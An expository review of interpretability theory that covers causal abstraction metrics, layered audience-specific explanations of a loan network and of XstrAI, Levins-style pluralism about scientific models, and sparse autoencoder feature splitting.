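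Interchange scores compare only final outputs, so a simpler model can score perfectly even if its intermediate steps are wrong. In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) compared over thirty measures on ten systems whose correct explanations were already known, including a gas and an old processor chip. They also constructed six subtle failures. Interchange accuracy detected two of them, while a new measure that also checks intermediate variables and disturbs the variables the explanation leaves out detected all six. Flipping the postcode flag is a disturbance of this kind, since the M model leaves the flag out. The only transformer among the ten systems was compiled from a known program, so the results may not carry over to trained language models.

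### Stacking one simplification on another

A simplification of a faithful simplification is itself faithful. Suppose τ₁ and ω₁ lead from the network to a middle model, and τ₂ and ω₂ lead from the middle model to a top model. For any intervention i that both steps cover,

τ₂(τ₁(network after i)) = τ₂(middle model after ω₁(i)) = top model after ω₂(ω₁(i)).

The left-hand equality holds because the middle model is faithful to the network, and the right-hand one because the top model is faithful to the middle model.

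Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with bubble sort, which sorts a list by going through it repeatedly and swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order. The most detailed model contains every comparison and swap. A simpler one keeps only the list after each pass. The next combines all the values that a position in the list ever holds into a single variable, and the simplest keeps only the final value in each position. If each model is faithful to the one before it, the simplest is also faithful to the most detailed. But the simplest model can't be used to predict what would happen if a particular comparison went wrong, because it has no variable for that comparison.

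When the steps are only approximate, their errors accumulate. Suppose a middle model gives the same decision as the network in 98% of tests, and a top model gives the same decision as the middle model in 98% of the same tests. The top model can disagree with the network only in tests where at least one step fails, so it agrees with the network in at least 96% of tests. This guarantee holds only if both scores come from the same set of tests, because a step that scores 98% on actual applicants may score 52% on the auditor's cases.

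Rischel and Weichwald (2021), in *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models*, prove a similar result for causal models that involve chance. If error is measured in a suitable way, the worst error of two successive simplifications is at most the sum of the worst errors of each. This bound can fail if error is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. They show this with a model of two air conditioners that affect the temperature of a room, in the case where both are at their highest setting. The first simplification removes the influence of one air conditioner, and the second removes the influence of the other.

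The two steps have errors of 0.22 and 0.39, but their combined error is 1.52, more than twice the sum. The original model gives a 39% chance of a temperature above the lowest point on the scale, and the final model gives 0.01%. With this measure, two steps with arbitrarily small errors can have an arbitrarily large combined error. Rischel and Weichwald recommend a related measure, the Jensen–Shannon distance, for which the combined error never exceeds the sum of the separate errors. On that measure, the errors are 0.2 and 0.22 for the separate steps and 0.37 for both together.

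Checking a simpler model piece by piece is less reliable than checking it as a whole. *Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning* (2023) gives a counterexample with a causal chain from X to Y to Z. The simpler model is exactly right about the effect of X on Y and the effect of Y on Z, but wrong about the effect of X on Z. Each check intervenes on a different variable, and the separate results don't show how the two effects are related. An auditor who wants to know how postcode affects decisions should therefore test the whole path from postcode to decision.

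### One network described at several levels

Stacking makes the single-model view precise. Geiger, Harding and Icard point out that people already describe computations at several levels of detail. For example, stochastic gradient descent is a general method for training networks. Adam is a version of it that adjusts the size of each step in a particular way, and a Python program that runs Adam must also specify a number for the learning rate. All three descriptions can be true of the same training run.

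They argue that a system carries out a computation only if the computation is a causal abstraction of the system, perhaps after a change of variables such as a rotation. An exact abstraction matches what the system does and what it would do under every intervention that the abstraction covers. So two exact abstractions of one network can't contradict each other, even if they have no variables in common. They also say that good explanations should suit the goals, limitations and background knowledge of the people who use them. On this view, the audience determines which simplification to use from among those that are faithful to the network.

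In the loan example, the counting model is enough for the regulator and the auditor, but not for the engineer. The counting model would be the same if the weight on c were 1.5 instead of 1, so the engineer can't use it to work out how far to reduce that weight. Any value from 1 up to 3 gives the same decisions, and a value from 0 up to 1 makes the flag irrelevant. The engineer can work out the reduction from the weights, which also determine the counting model.

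On the question of truth, this is good support for the single-model view, but it is weaker support for the view that researchers can produce what each audience needs. Researchers can use the theory to check whether a proposed simplification is faithful, but someone has to propose it first. Saulus and colleagues observe that finding one is difficult for tasks that people don't fully understand, such as predicting how proteins fold. They offer a method for learning the simpler model from data, and prove that it works when many low-level variables share the same causes and effects. Even then, the simplifications for different audiences may not form a single series in which each simplifies the one before it, in which case someone who needs two of them has to find a way to combine them.

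### Inputs that nobody has tested

A simpler model can pass every test researchers run and still be wrong about an input they didn't test. Suppose another lender's network copies input a to an internal variable x, approves when x is 1, and ignores a second input, d. In every case the researchers test, a and d happen to be equal. They propose a model in which d determines x and x determines the decision. This model predicts every decision in their tests correctly, even when they intervene on x. But if someone then applies with a = 1 and d = 0, the network approves the application while the model predicts a refusal.

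Besides making one bad prediction, the model was wrong about the cause of every earlier decision. An engineer who relied on it would try to change decisions by changing d, which would have no effect.

One reply is that no method can avoid this problem without making assumptions. For any list of tested inputs, a second network could behave identically on all of them and differently on some other input, and we couldn't tell from the tests which network we have. So it is unfair to blame causal abstraction in particular, although researchers who use it should state what they assume about untested inputs.

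Another reply is that an explanation should state the conditions under which it holds, which here would be that a and d are equal. Some networks learn rules that work for nearly all ordinary inputs but fail on inputs designed to defeat them, and an account of the ordinary cases is still useful. But the condition only ensures that the model's predictions are correct. The model would still identify d as the cause when the cause is a.

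For this network, a single test that sets a and d to different values would expose the mistake. No applicant has such a combination, but researchers can run a neural network on any input they like. A large network has far too many combinations to try, so researchers have to sample.

Méloux and colleagues gave transformers of increasing size a ranking task and paired them with a false explanation that was wrong in a smaller and smaller share of cases. The number of tests needed to detect the error grew in proportion to its rarity, and network size made no difference. If an explanation is wrong in a share p of tests, the chance of missing the error in n random tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of catching the M model's mistake, we need 149 pairs drawn from the population, 11 drawn evenly from all 64, or 5 with flipped flags. For an error that occurs once in a million tests, we would need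 about three million tests.

Nobody can test everything, so people also have to rely on what they know about the mechanism. Geiger, Harding and Icard give the example of a child who has solved the puzzle with two pairs of shapes. If she solved it by checking each pair and comparing the results, she should also manage a version with arrows, as long as she can tell up from down. For language models, they cite a 2025 experiment in which Jing Huang and colleagues located such internal variables and used them to help predict how a model would behave on altered versions of a task. A model that can judge whether a price lies between two numbers, for instance, might face the same question in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira.

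This kind of prediction works only if the variables in the explanation correspond to something the system uses. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a circuit for the shapes puzzle that computes whether the first pair matches and also computes the final answer directly from all four shapes. No component represents whether the second pair matches. We can still work that out by comparing the two values the circuit computes, and with sufficiently complicated interventions the circuit counts as an implementation of the original algorithm. They are inclined to accept this as an explanation of one precisely defined behaviour. But they think an explanation whose variables are too unlike what the system uses is unlikely to help predict what the system will do with new inputs.

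## Layered explanations built on shared evidence

Researchers can test whether a simplification is faithful, but someone still has to write the version that an auditor or a customer will read. Several groups have proposed writing these versions as layered explanations, which are accounts at different levels of detail that all link to the same evidence. Layered explanations would put the single-model view into practice if that evidence were a causal model of the network, but most of the proposals use other kinds of evidence.

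### One record, several versions

Zhu and colleagues describe a design pattern called "shared evidence with audience-specific views". The shared evidence is a set of records an organisation keeps about an AI system, including its requirements, claims about it, test results and observations from use. The organisation produces a view for each audience, such as engineers, decision-makers or members of the public. It has to state what each view simplifies and point readers to supporting material or an expert. When a claim or a piece of evidence changes, someone has to review every view that depends on it.

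Keeping the records in one place does not ensure that everyone who relies on an explanation learns when its evidence is questioned. In one of the paper's hypothetical cases, scientists study how an energy-storage material degrades while operators run it within approved limits. A new observation then casts doubt on a claim used in an explanation. Someone has to review the science, and someone else has to check whether the limits are still right. If someone only updates the shared records, the operators may never find out.

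Zhu and colleagues cite two products that already use part of the pattern. The customer-service company Intercom has AI tools that answer customers and support staff from the same collection of documents. Google's NotebookLM can summarize the same sources in audio for listeners with different levels of expertise. But explanations based on documents can only be consistent with those documents, which may contain nothing about how a network computes its output.

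*GFGE* (Zhong, 2026) proposes a framework with stricter links. Every claim has a record of its source, the operation that produced it, any earlier claims it relies on, and its scope, assumptions and limitations. The audience affects only the final step, which selects, orders and words recorded claims but may not add new ones. A source can be a circuit that the network uses, so the framework can include a causal model of the network's internals. Zhong checks that the framework can describe many existing methods, but does not test the quality of the explanations.

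The framework holds the evidence fixed only for a given question and context. An engineer who asks which weight to change and an auditor who asks whether postcode matters may need evidence records with little in common. Both records would describe the same network, but the framework does not guarantee that their findings fit together.

### Importance scores as the shared base

Systems that write explanations for different audiences often start by scoring how much each input contributed to a decision. A popular method, SHAP, uses Shapley values as the scores. We can calculate them for the loan network if we assume that the four combinations of income and debt are equally common. The network then approves 27% of applicants.

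Consider an applicant with adequate income, high debt and no postcode flag, whom the network refuses. If we know only that her income is adequate, her chance of approval is 52%. When we learn about her debt it falls to 4%, and when we learn that she has no flag it falls to 0. In this order, income contributes +0.25, debt −0.48 and postcode −0.04. The Shapley value of each input is its average contribution over all six possible orders:

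income +0.13, debt −0.37, postcode −0.03.

These add up to −0.27, the difference between her result and the average. Postcode appears to matter very little, yet she would have got the loan if she'd had the flag. Postcode's score is small because few applicants have the flag, so learning that she lacks it hardly changes the prediction. The scores depend only on the network's decisions, so they can't distinguish the network from the rival account that adds debt to postcode first.

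Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2026) interviewed twenty finance professionals for *Trade-offs in Financial AI* and found that some already translate such scores for other people. A developer at a bank had shown SHAP plots to a business team, but the team was used to a different kind of statistic and didn't understand them. He made a "translation layer" by hand, sorting the inputs' effects into linear, inverse and complex. These categories suited the way the team thought, though "complex" doesn't describe what the effect is.

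Another interviewee, who certifies AI systems, said that the amount of technical detail depends on who wants the explanation and how far back in the process they look. A customer gets a simple reason, such as "no, because your balance is too low". Developers and auditors trace the decision back through earlier steps, so they need more technical explanations.

Some of the professionals interviewed now use language models to put Shapley values into plainer words. One warned that the resulting explanation may have little to do with the actual input and said people must keep checking it by hand. The interviewees worked mostly for European institutions and described their own practice. The study can't show whether customers find the short reasons useful.

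*Explainability in Context* (Bello, Bello and colleagues, 2025) proposes a framework with three levels. At the first, technical methods such as SHAP produce an explanation of the model. At the second, experts question and refine it. At the third, a language model explains the decision to the public in conversation. The explanations are supposed to stay consistent because the language model works from the technical one.

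The paper illustrates this with GPT-4's explanations of loan refusals. One applicant's scores are −0.35 for a credit rating of 580, −0.25 for an income of $28,000, −0.15 for existing debt and +0.10 for length of employment. GPT-4 reports them correctly. When the applicant asks about a higher income, it replies that at around $50,000 the income score might rise to about zero or above. The four scores don't support this estimate. Someone would have to run the loan model with the new income to check it, and GPT-4 offers a simulation only after giving the estimate. Under Zhong's rules, the estimate would be a new claim that needs its own evidence.

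In another illustration, a small decision tree makes the loan decision, so the shared base is a complete causal model. The tree refuses anyone with a credit rating below 600. At 600 or above, it approves people who earn more than $40,000 or have worked for at least two years. The applicant has a rating of 580, earns $28,000 and has worked for six years, so she would get the loan if her rating rose to 600. GPT-4 gives the right reason for the refusal, but tells her only that a better rating would make her "eligible for full evaluation". It leaves out the fact that would have helped her most, even though the shared base is complete, and adds advice about paying bills on time, which isn't in the tree. Bello and colleagues offer these cases as illustrations and say the framework still needs empirical validation.

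### A system that writes for three audiences

In *Who Are You Explaining To?* (2026), Musicco, Lombardi and colleagues built and tested XstrAI, a system that explains predictions of diabetes and stroke to clinicians, patients and data scientists. The predictions come from random forests, which combine many decision trees, and are right 68% of the time for diabetes and 77% for stroke. For each case, the explanations for all three audiences start from the same fixed file, the ExplanationCard, which contains the patient's data, the prediction, the SHAP scores and limits on what the explanations may claim.

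Three language-model agents produce each version. The Framer plans the order, tone and cautions, the Narrator writes the text, and the Reviewer checks it and can send it back up to twice. The Reviewer looks for invented facts, effects with the wrong direction or size, claims about diagnosis or causes, medical advice, and language that doesn't suit the audience. In one stroke case, it rejected text for a patient that gave hypertension and gender as reasons for a positive prediction, when both had pushed the prediction the other way. The Reviewer compares each version with the card and the Framer's plan, but not the patient's version with the clinician's.

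Musicco and colleagues compared XstrAI with 11 other configurations that used the same cards. The simplest gave a language model one prompt and asked for a general explanation. Some named the audience in the prompt, while others left it out but added a reviewer, in one case with a rule-based checker. They also tested a version of Explingo, an earlier system that writes one short text for everyone.

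A language model extracted the claims from each text so the researchers could compare them with the card. Three other language models ranked the texts for each audience. Fifteen people, five from each audience, each rated six XstrAI texts written for their audience.

| Result for XstrAI | Clinicians | Data scientists | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the card on input values | 0.998 | 0.994 | 0 |
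| Agreement on direction of effects | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.698 |
| Agreement on order of importance | 0.989 | 0.988 | 0.789 |
| Place in the ranking of 14 systems | 1st | 3rd | 1st |
| Usefulness, rated by people (out of 5) | 4.3 | 3.6 | 3.5 |
| Trust, rated by people (out of 5) | 4.1 | 3.3 | 3.0 |

The patients' version deliberately leaves out the raw values. It also moves things patients can change, such as body mass index, up the list by 0.62 places on average, and things they can't change, such as age, down by 0.31. The low agreement on direction is harder to justify. When the researchers simply told a language model to write for a patient, its texts scored 0.99 on this measure. Some of XstrAI's shortfall may come from vague wording rather than reversed effects. The judges preferred XstrAI's texts for patients even though those texts conveyed the evidence less accurately.

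The judges also identified the intended audience of every XstrAI text across 208 cases, so the versions clearly differ, but this doesn't show that readers can do more with them. The "patients" in the survey were lay people, and their ratings for usefulness and trust were lukewarm. XstrAI ranked first for clinicians, but that is also weak evidence because the judges often disagreed about which texts suited clinicians. For data scientists, the two best systems used a single prompt that named the audience.

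XstrAI shows that a system can produce recognisably different versions of an explanation from one fixed base. But that base is a list of scores for each patient, so the experiment can't show whether a causal model of a network's internals would serve several audiences. The card contains little that an engineer could use to repair a network.

Mestre, Albert and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability Solution Space*, instead choose a separate explanation method for each purpose. Their example is a bank's fraud detection system, which checks about 4.2 million card payments a day. They recommend SHAP scores for engineers and for audit logs, and weekly if-then rules for compliance reports. Customers who dispute a blocked payment would learn which changes would have let it through, such as a smaller amount and a merchant in their own country.

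They made these choices by rating five methods from 1 to 5 on qualities such as fidelity and ease of understanding, based on earlier literature rather than new measurements. The methods all explain the same fraud model but share no other evidence. The if-then rules come from a decision tree that imitates the fraud model, so their reason for a blocked payment could differ from the one the SHAP scores suggest.

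### Text written from circuits

A direct test of the single-model view would start from what happens inside a network, and researchers have built some of the parts it needs. Attribution graphs trace how internal features contribute to a particular output. In *ADAG* (2026), a language model describes a group of features, and the researchers score the description by having a language model predict the group's effects from it. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026), GPT-5 mini describes features of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model, using five pieces of text that activate each feature and the words the feature makes more or less likely.

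In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) tested language-model agents on 84 partly artificial circuits with known explanations. The agents gave useful accounts of individual components and of whole tasks. The stronger ones usually began with a hypothesis that fitted their observations. Agents more often failed when testing their hypotheses, because their test plans were incomplete or their code didn't run. A system that writes for the public would first need to test its hypotheses reliably, since a well-worded explanation is no use if the account of the circuit is wrong.

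*Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) comes closer to writing for an audience. Claude Sonnet 4.6 plays an intensive-care physician and explains a model's prediction of whether a patient will die, in fewer than 150 words and using only the analysis it receives. Another language model then judges which of two explanations would be more useful to a clinician, the system's only audience. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) uses fixed code instead of a language model to derive statements for two recipients from circuits. None of these systems has a language model explain the same circuit to several audiences.

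### Who chooses what to leave out

The main objection to layered explanations is that whoever writes the versions decides what each audience doesn't see. Suppose the lender adopts XstrAI's approach to patients and emphasises what customers can change. The refused applicant's letter might read: "We refused your application because of your debts. If you reduce them, we will approve it." This is true, but it omits that a different postcode would also have got her the loan.

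Like her, 48% of all applicants are refused by the network but would be approved if they had the flag. The lender could send each of them a true letter about income or debt that never mentions postcode. It might do this to hide the flag's influence, or because it sincerely wants to give useful advice. Either way, the applicants would have no reason to ask about postcode.

If the shared base is wrong or incomplete, the explanations built on it can all be consistent with one another and still mislead everyone. Zhu and colleagues warn that a shared account can become an "authorised interpretation", and suggest that adversarial scrutiny may require independent accounts.

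Defenders of layered explanations can reply that links to shared evidence let one audience check the explanation given to another. An auditor could read the customers' letters, follow the links and discover the role of postcode. Zhu and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a public account of an energy forecast omits uncertainty that the technical account includes. A named person has to compare both accounts with the current forecasts, then correct or withdraw the misleading one.

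For this to work, the auditor needs access to the evidence, which privacy rules may restrict. Somebody also has to be interested enough to ask how the model works. One professional in the study by Evite and colleagues said he didn't really get such questions because regulation in his market was still weak.

The auditor has to look for omissions as well as contradictions. The letter about debt doesn't contradict a report that mentions postcode, so a search for contradictions alone would miss the omission. If the shared evidence consists of SHAP scores, the auditor will see a score of −0.03 for postcode and may reasonably conclude that postcode was unimportant.

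With a causal model, the auditor can change each input that the letter omits. Changing the applicant's income makes no difference, but changing the flag gets her the loan, so the letter left out something that could have changed the result. This is a good reason to prefer a causal model as the shared base. In a large network, though, any short explanation will omit many things that could change the output, and someone will still have to decide which of them matter.

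None of these works tests whether one audience can catch another's omissions. Zhu and colleagues use hypothetical cases, and the people who rated XstrAI's texts saw only their own group's versions. A direct test would be to give auditors customer letters with known omissions, let half the auditors follow links to the evidence, and compare how many omissions each half found.

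## The pluralist view: every simplification serves some purposes at the cost of others

Every short explanation leaves things out, and pluralists argue that no single set of omissions suits every purpose. One audience may need a detail that distracts another. Biologists took this view of their own models long before anyone applied it to neural networks.

### Levins and the models of population biology

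Levins wrote *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966) when two branches of biology needed to merge. Population geneticists tracked how common each genotype was and usually assumed a constant environment. Population ecologists let the environment vary and studied many species together, but treated all members of a species as genetically alike. Evidence was growing that evolution and changes in population size happen on similar timescales, so biologists had to deal with both at once.

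Levins thought a complete model might need 100 simultaneous equations and hundreds of parameters, many of which would each take a lifetime to measure. The equations would be too hard for even good computers to solve. If someone did solve them, the answer would consist of "quotients of sums of products of parameters", which would mean nothing to readers.

So biologists have to simplify. They want a model to be general (covering many populations), realistic (including the factors that really operate), and precise (giving exact numbers). Levins argued that no manageable model can maximize all three, and that biologists had responded in different ways.

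| What they gave up | Who did so | What they gained |
|---|---|---|
| Generality | Many fishery biologists | Accurate short-term predictions for particular organisms |
| Realism | Most physicists who took up population biology | Exact results from general equations that omit, for example, time lags |
| Precision | Levins and Robert MacArthur | Predictions about which of two groups will have more of something, without saying how much |

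Simplifying also loses information that nobody can recover from the simpler model. In one of Levins's examples, an environment can be uncertain because it changes over time, is patchy or produces little food. Biologists can treat all three as one quantity and predict that a species in an uncertain environment will evolve to use a wider range of conditions. But someone who knows only how uncertain the environment is can't tell why it is uncertain. Similarly, a refused loan applicant who learns only that her m is 1 can't tell whether her income or her debt is the problem.

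Levins's remedy was to study the same problem with several models, because a result that comes from one model may depend on how that model simplifies. A standard equation for the growth of a population is

dx/dt = rx(K − x)/K,

where x is the size of the population, r is its natural rate of increase and K is the number that the environment can support. One can derive from it that species with a high r have smaller populations on average, since a high r also speeds up the crash when x is above K. Levins pointed out that the result can reverse if predators remove a share p of the population. Growth then stops when r(K − x)/K = p, so the population settles at x = K(1 − p/r). With K = 1,000 and p = 0.1, it settles at 500 if r is 0.2 and at 800 if r is 0.5.

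The prediction about uncertain environments held up better. Levins derived it from a model with two separate habitats, one with a continuous range of environments, and one with a specific genetic mechanism. He wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies", and he trusted this prediction because the three models simplify in different ways.

Even a single audience has a reason to keep several models, because if all the explanations of a network come from one high-level model, their agreement is no evidence that the model is right.

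### A trade-off that follows from logic

Philosophers disagree about how strict Levins's trade-off is. Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected that in some cases generality, realism and precision can't vary independently, so modellers may not have to trade them off. Odenbaugh (2003) defends Levins in *Complex Systems, Trade-Offs, and Theoretical Population Biology*. Levins's argument was about people with severe limitations who study complex systems, and a proof about the formal properties of models doesn't settle what such people can do.

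In *The Structure of Tradeoffs in Model Building*, Matthewson and Weisberg (2009) distinguish three types of trade-off and show that several relationships between the precision of a model's parameters and two types of generality involve a trade-off.

The loan network shows why a trade-off between precision and generality can be logically unavoidable. "The weight on c is at least 1 and less than 3" is less precise than "The weight on c is 1", but it is true of every version of the network that makes the same decisions with its other numbers unchanged. Any narrower range would exclude some of those possible networks. In practice, a narrower range might still cover every network in use, for instance if every lender that used such a network had chosen a weight of 1.

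### Five goals and one nerve cell

Hochstein (2017), in *Why one model is never enough*, applies similar reasoning to explanation. He lists five goals that philosophers have considered essential to a scientific explanation:

1. It helps people understand the phenomenon.
2. It lets them predict when the phenomenon will occur.
3. It identifies general patterns that all instances follow.
4. It identifies the mechanism that produces the phenomenon.
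5. It lets people control or reproduce the phenomenon.

His main example is the action potential, the electrical pulse that Craver's imaginary lecturer was trying to explain. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations for the pulse in a squid's giant axon. The equations describe how the flow of sodium and potassium depends on voltage and time, but not what in the cell causes this. In the 1960s other researchers removed variables from the equations to produce the FitzHugh–Nagumo model, which is easier to picture and applies to many different neurons.

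A scientist can make the variables of the FitzHugh–Nagumo model stand for the parts of one kind of cell. The model then describes a mechanism, but it no longer covers cells that work differently. It will probably still be too abstract to show her how to intervene in the cell, and adding the quantities she needs for that makes it harder to understand. Hochstein cites two specialists who warn that such a model can quickly become too complex to analyse, even with a computer.

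A model that gives researchers more control can also make worse predictions. Conductance-based models describe a neuron using quantities that researchers can measure and intervene on. But researchers usually measure these quantities in different neurons, average the results and then adjust them. The finished model often doesn't behave as real neurons do in experiments.

A model of the mechanism can have a similar problem. To describe how a system's parts work together, scientists usually leave out its surroundings and history. Those can change how a real system behaves, so the model's predictions are less accurate.

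### What the audience contributes

Lewis and Railton hold that the full causal story is the same for everyone and that the audience affects only which part of it people hear. Potochnik argues in *Scientific Explanation* that the audience's interests also help determine which facts are explanatory.

Her example is that vampire bats that have found blood regurgitate some of it for others in their group that haven't. The question is why they share selectively rather than not at all. One answer is that an unsuccessful hunter is at high risk of starving, so a bat that shares does better in the long run because others later share with it. Another answer describes how the behaviour passes between generations, perhaps through genes or through young bats learning it from the adults that raise them. A biologist who studies natural selection wants the first answer, while one who studies inheritance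 wants the second. Both ask the same question and have the same alternative in mind, so Lewis's rule for choosing an answer doesn't determine which answer to give.

The biologists could combine the answers, but Potochnik thinks that both audiences would be worse off, because the result would be longer and could mislead them. If biologists interested in natural selection hear a lot about learning, they may conclude that the benefit of sharing depends on how bats learn to share. It doesn't, so they would have drawn a false conclusion from true statements. Similarly, a regulator who reads that the weight on c is exactly 1 might think that the exact figure matters, although a weight of 1.5 would give the same decisions.

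This is a strong argument against giving everyone the complete model, but a weaker one against using it as a source, because the person who writes the regulator's version can leave out the exact weight. Potochnik accepts that the facts don't change with our interests. She objects to a complete explanation of Lewis's kind because it offers no guidance on which explanations to give. A network's weights don't offer that guidance either, so an engineer who knows every weight still has to find out what the regulator needs to decide.

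### The argument and its limits

The pluralist argument has four premises:

1. Different audiences use explanations of a network for different purposes.
2. A model that is simple enough for an audience to use leaves out some of the distinctions in the network.
3. Some of the distinctions that one audience has to leave out are ones that another audience needs.
4. An explanation is good for an audience only if it serves that audience's purpose.

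So no single usable model is a good explanation for every audience. This argument doesn't apply to the loan network, whose full model is two short formulas that all four audiences could use. For a large network, the argument depends largely on why an audience has to leave distinctions out, since there would be no conflict if the audience could keep them.

Hochstein attributes the trade-offs to the nature of representation, the limits of human thought and the limits of computers. Only some of these would affect a machine audience, such as a proof checker.

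| Source of the trade-off | Example | Does it remain for a machine? |
|---|---|---|
| Nature of representation | One statement can't give this network's exact weight and also cover networks with other weights | Yes, but the machine can store a separate statement for each purpose |
| Human cognitive limits | A regulator can't follow a model with thousands of features | No, though the machine may have limits of its own |
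| Limited computation | Nobody can run a large network on every possible input | Yes |

Faster computers help with the last of these, but not enough. A network with 100 yes-or-no inputs has 2¹⁰⁰ possible input combinations, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. A computer that tried a billion every second would need about 40 trillion years to try them all. Establishing something about all of them therefore requires a shortcut, and a shortcut that works for one question may be useless for another.

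Several of the biologists' difficulties disappear for neural networks. Levins worried about parameters that would take a lifetime to measure, but an engineer can read every weight from a file. He also worried about equations that computers couldn't solve, but a computer can run a network on any given input. Researchers studying a network don't have to average measurements from different individuals, the practice that makes the neuron models bad at prediction. The network also has no unrecorded history that might affect its output, because everything training left behind is in the weights.

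Levins's remaining complaint is that the full answer would mean nothing to us. The pluralist case about networks therefore relies mainly on the limits of human readers and the difficulty of covering every input. This case is narrower than the one about biology, but it still applies to most people who need explanations, because engineers, auditors and regulators all have to read them.

### Looking for a network's natural parts

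Williams and colleagues reject the idea that a network has one true decomposition, and point out that biologists rarely find a single correct level of analysis either. An account of a brain circuit may treat a neuron's firing as one simple step, while an account of the neuron explains that firing by the opening and closing of ion channels. Neither level is more mechanistic than the other. They suggest that the most useful way to divide a network into parts may also depend on whether a researcher wants to control outputs, understand how a model generalises or detect deception.

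The best place to test this idea is the sparse autoencoder, a popular tool for finding features. It takes the activations x at one point in a network, converts them into a longer list of numbers f, most of which are zero, and uses that list to build an approximate copy x̂ of the original. Each position in the list is a latent, and researchers try to work out what each latent responds to. In its basic form, training makes this quantity as small as possible:

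‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f).

The first term measures the error in the copy, and S(f) penalizes using many latents at once. The researcher chooses the penalty's strength, λ, and the number of latents, called the dictionary size.

The size of the autoencoder affects which features a researcher finds. In an early study, one latent responded to base64, a way of writing data as ordinary characters. A larger autoencoder had three latents in its place, which responded to letters, digits and encoded text. Researchers call this feature splitting. Many regard it as a problem to solve, but Williams and colleagues point out that it is a problem only if a network has a single correct set of features.

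In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether autoencoders find units that are unique, complete and indivisible. They worked mainly with GPT-2 Small, an early language model, and trained eight autoencoders on it with 768 to 98,304 latents.

They tested completeness by adding latents from a larger autoencoder to a smaller one. If the copy x̂ improves, the latent added information that the smaller autoencoder lacked. If the copy gets worse, the smaller autoencoder already had that information, which is now included twice. Testing every combination would take too long, so they sorted latents by how closely their directions matched those in the smaller autoencoder, using a threshold that predicted the effect fairly well.

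By this measure, 657 of the 1,536 latents in the larger autoencoder had no counterpart in the smaller one, which had 768. One of the 657 responded to the phrase "make sure". Where that latent was active, average error was 0.29 higher than elsewhere for the larger autoencoder and 0.59 higher for the smaller one. The smaller autoencoder was missing information as well as describing things more coarsely.

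A larger dictionary isn't better in every way, though. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small autoencoder might have six latents, one for each colour and each shape, and use two of them to describe a blue square. A larger one might have nine latents, one for each combination, and use only one. The larger set then incurs a smaller penalty for the number of latents used, even though "blue square" is less basic than "blue" or "square".

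Leask and colleagues looked for combinations like this by training a second autoencoder on the latents of the first. It described each of 49,152 latents using about four parts from a set of 2,304. The parts of a latent for Albert Einstein included science, famous people, astronomy, German and words that start with a capital E. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, the language model GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

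The parts carry real information about the latents, but they account for only 55% of the variation in the latents' directions, so much of what distinguishes one latent from another is missing from its list of parts. Still, many latents can be divided at least roughly, which is enough to cast doubt on the idea that they are basic units.

Leask and colleagues conclude that researchers should try several dictionary sizes and choose the one that suits their task. For example, suppose a language model reads loan applications, and a small autoencoder has one latent for addresses while a larger one has a latent for each district. An auditor could switch off the single latent to see what happens without any address information. An auditor who suspects the lender of avoiding one district would need the finer latents. However, Leask and colleagues didn't test which size works best for which task, and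 they remain uncertain whether a network has a basic set of units. Their experiments show that one tool gives different answers at different settings, but pluralists also need evidence that different answers are better for different purposes.

### Newer evidence for shared features

Autoencoders of different sizes may have more in common than feature splitting suggests. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) propose that networks do have basic features, and that larger autoencoders recover more of them, starting with the most common.

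They start from a mathematical result about networks whose activations are always exactly the sum of at most K features from a fixed list. Under certain conditions, a shorter list sometimes requires at least 2K features. They compare this to inventing words. Someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day might coin the word "sidewalktree". To describe a tree on its own, that person would need a second word, "nosidewalk", to cancel part of the first. Separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" would be more efficient.

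The theorem also appears to rule out replacing "blue" and "square" with "blue square", since that would describe each input with fewer features, but it requires the strengths of the features to vary freely. If every blue square is equally blue and equally square, one latent can replace two, and the theorem doesn't apply. Whether it applies to real networks therefore depends on how their features vary, which a proof can't establish.

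Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two embedding models, which represent a text's content as a list of numbers. They trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 latents. About 70% of the features in the autoencoders with roughly 4,000 latents had matches in all five larger sizes. When they trained autoencoders on different collections of text, 26% to 59% of the features matched. For principal component analysis, an older method, the figure was mostly 0% and never more than 15%.

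Some broad features that split into narrower ones disappeared in a mid-sized autoencoder and came back in a larger one, alongside the narrow ones. In tests on geography, species and the first letters of words, the largest or second-largest autoencoder was best at recovering features at every level of detail.

If this holds for models that generate text, it will support the single-model view. One large dictionary could contain both "address" and the individual districts, and each auditor could choose the level of detail they need. However, some features have no match in dictionaries of other sizes, and the theory works only if researchers choose a suitable limit on how many features are active at once.

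Some of the disagreement between autoencoders may also matter less than it seems. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders that differed only in the random numbers used to start their training. Features that reappeared from run to run carried most of the information the network needed for its predictions. The unstable features had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare details of spelling or wording. Even these reflected a structure that was the same in every run, but each autoencoder divided it differently. When several circuits fit the same behaviour, researchers similarly ask how much the differences matter.

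Other researchers have tried to build several levels of detail into one tool. A Matryoshka autoencoder contains smaller dictionaries inside larger ones, so that the early latents stay broad while later ones become specific. The 2025 paper *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* reports that this design substantially reduces feature splitting on the language model Gemma-2-2B but doesn't guarantee the same useful features in every training run.

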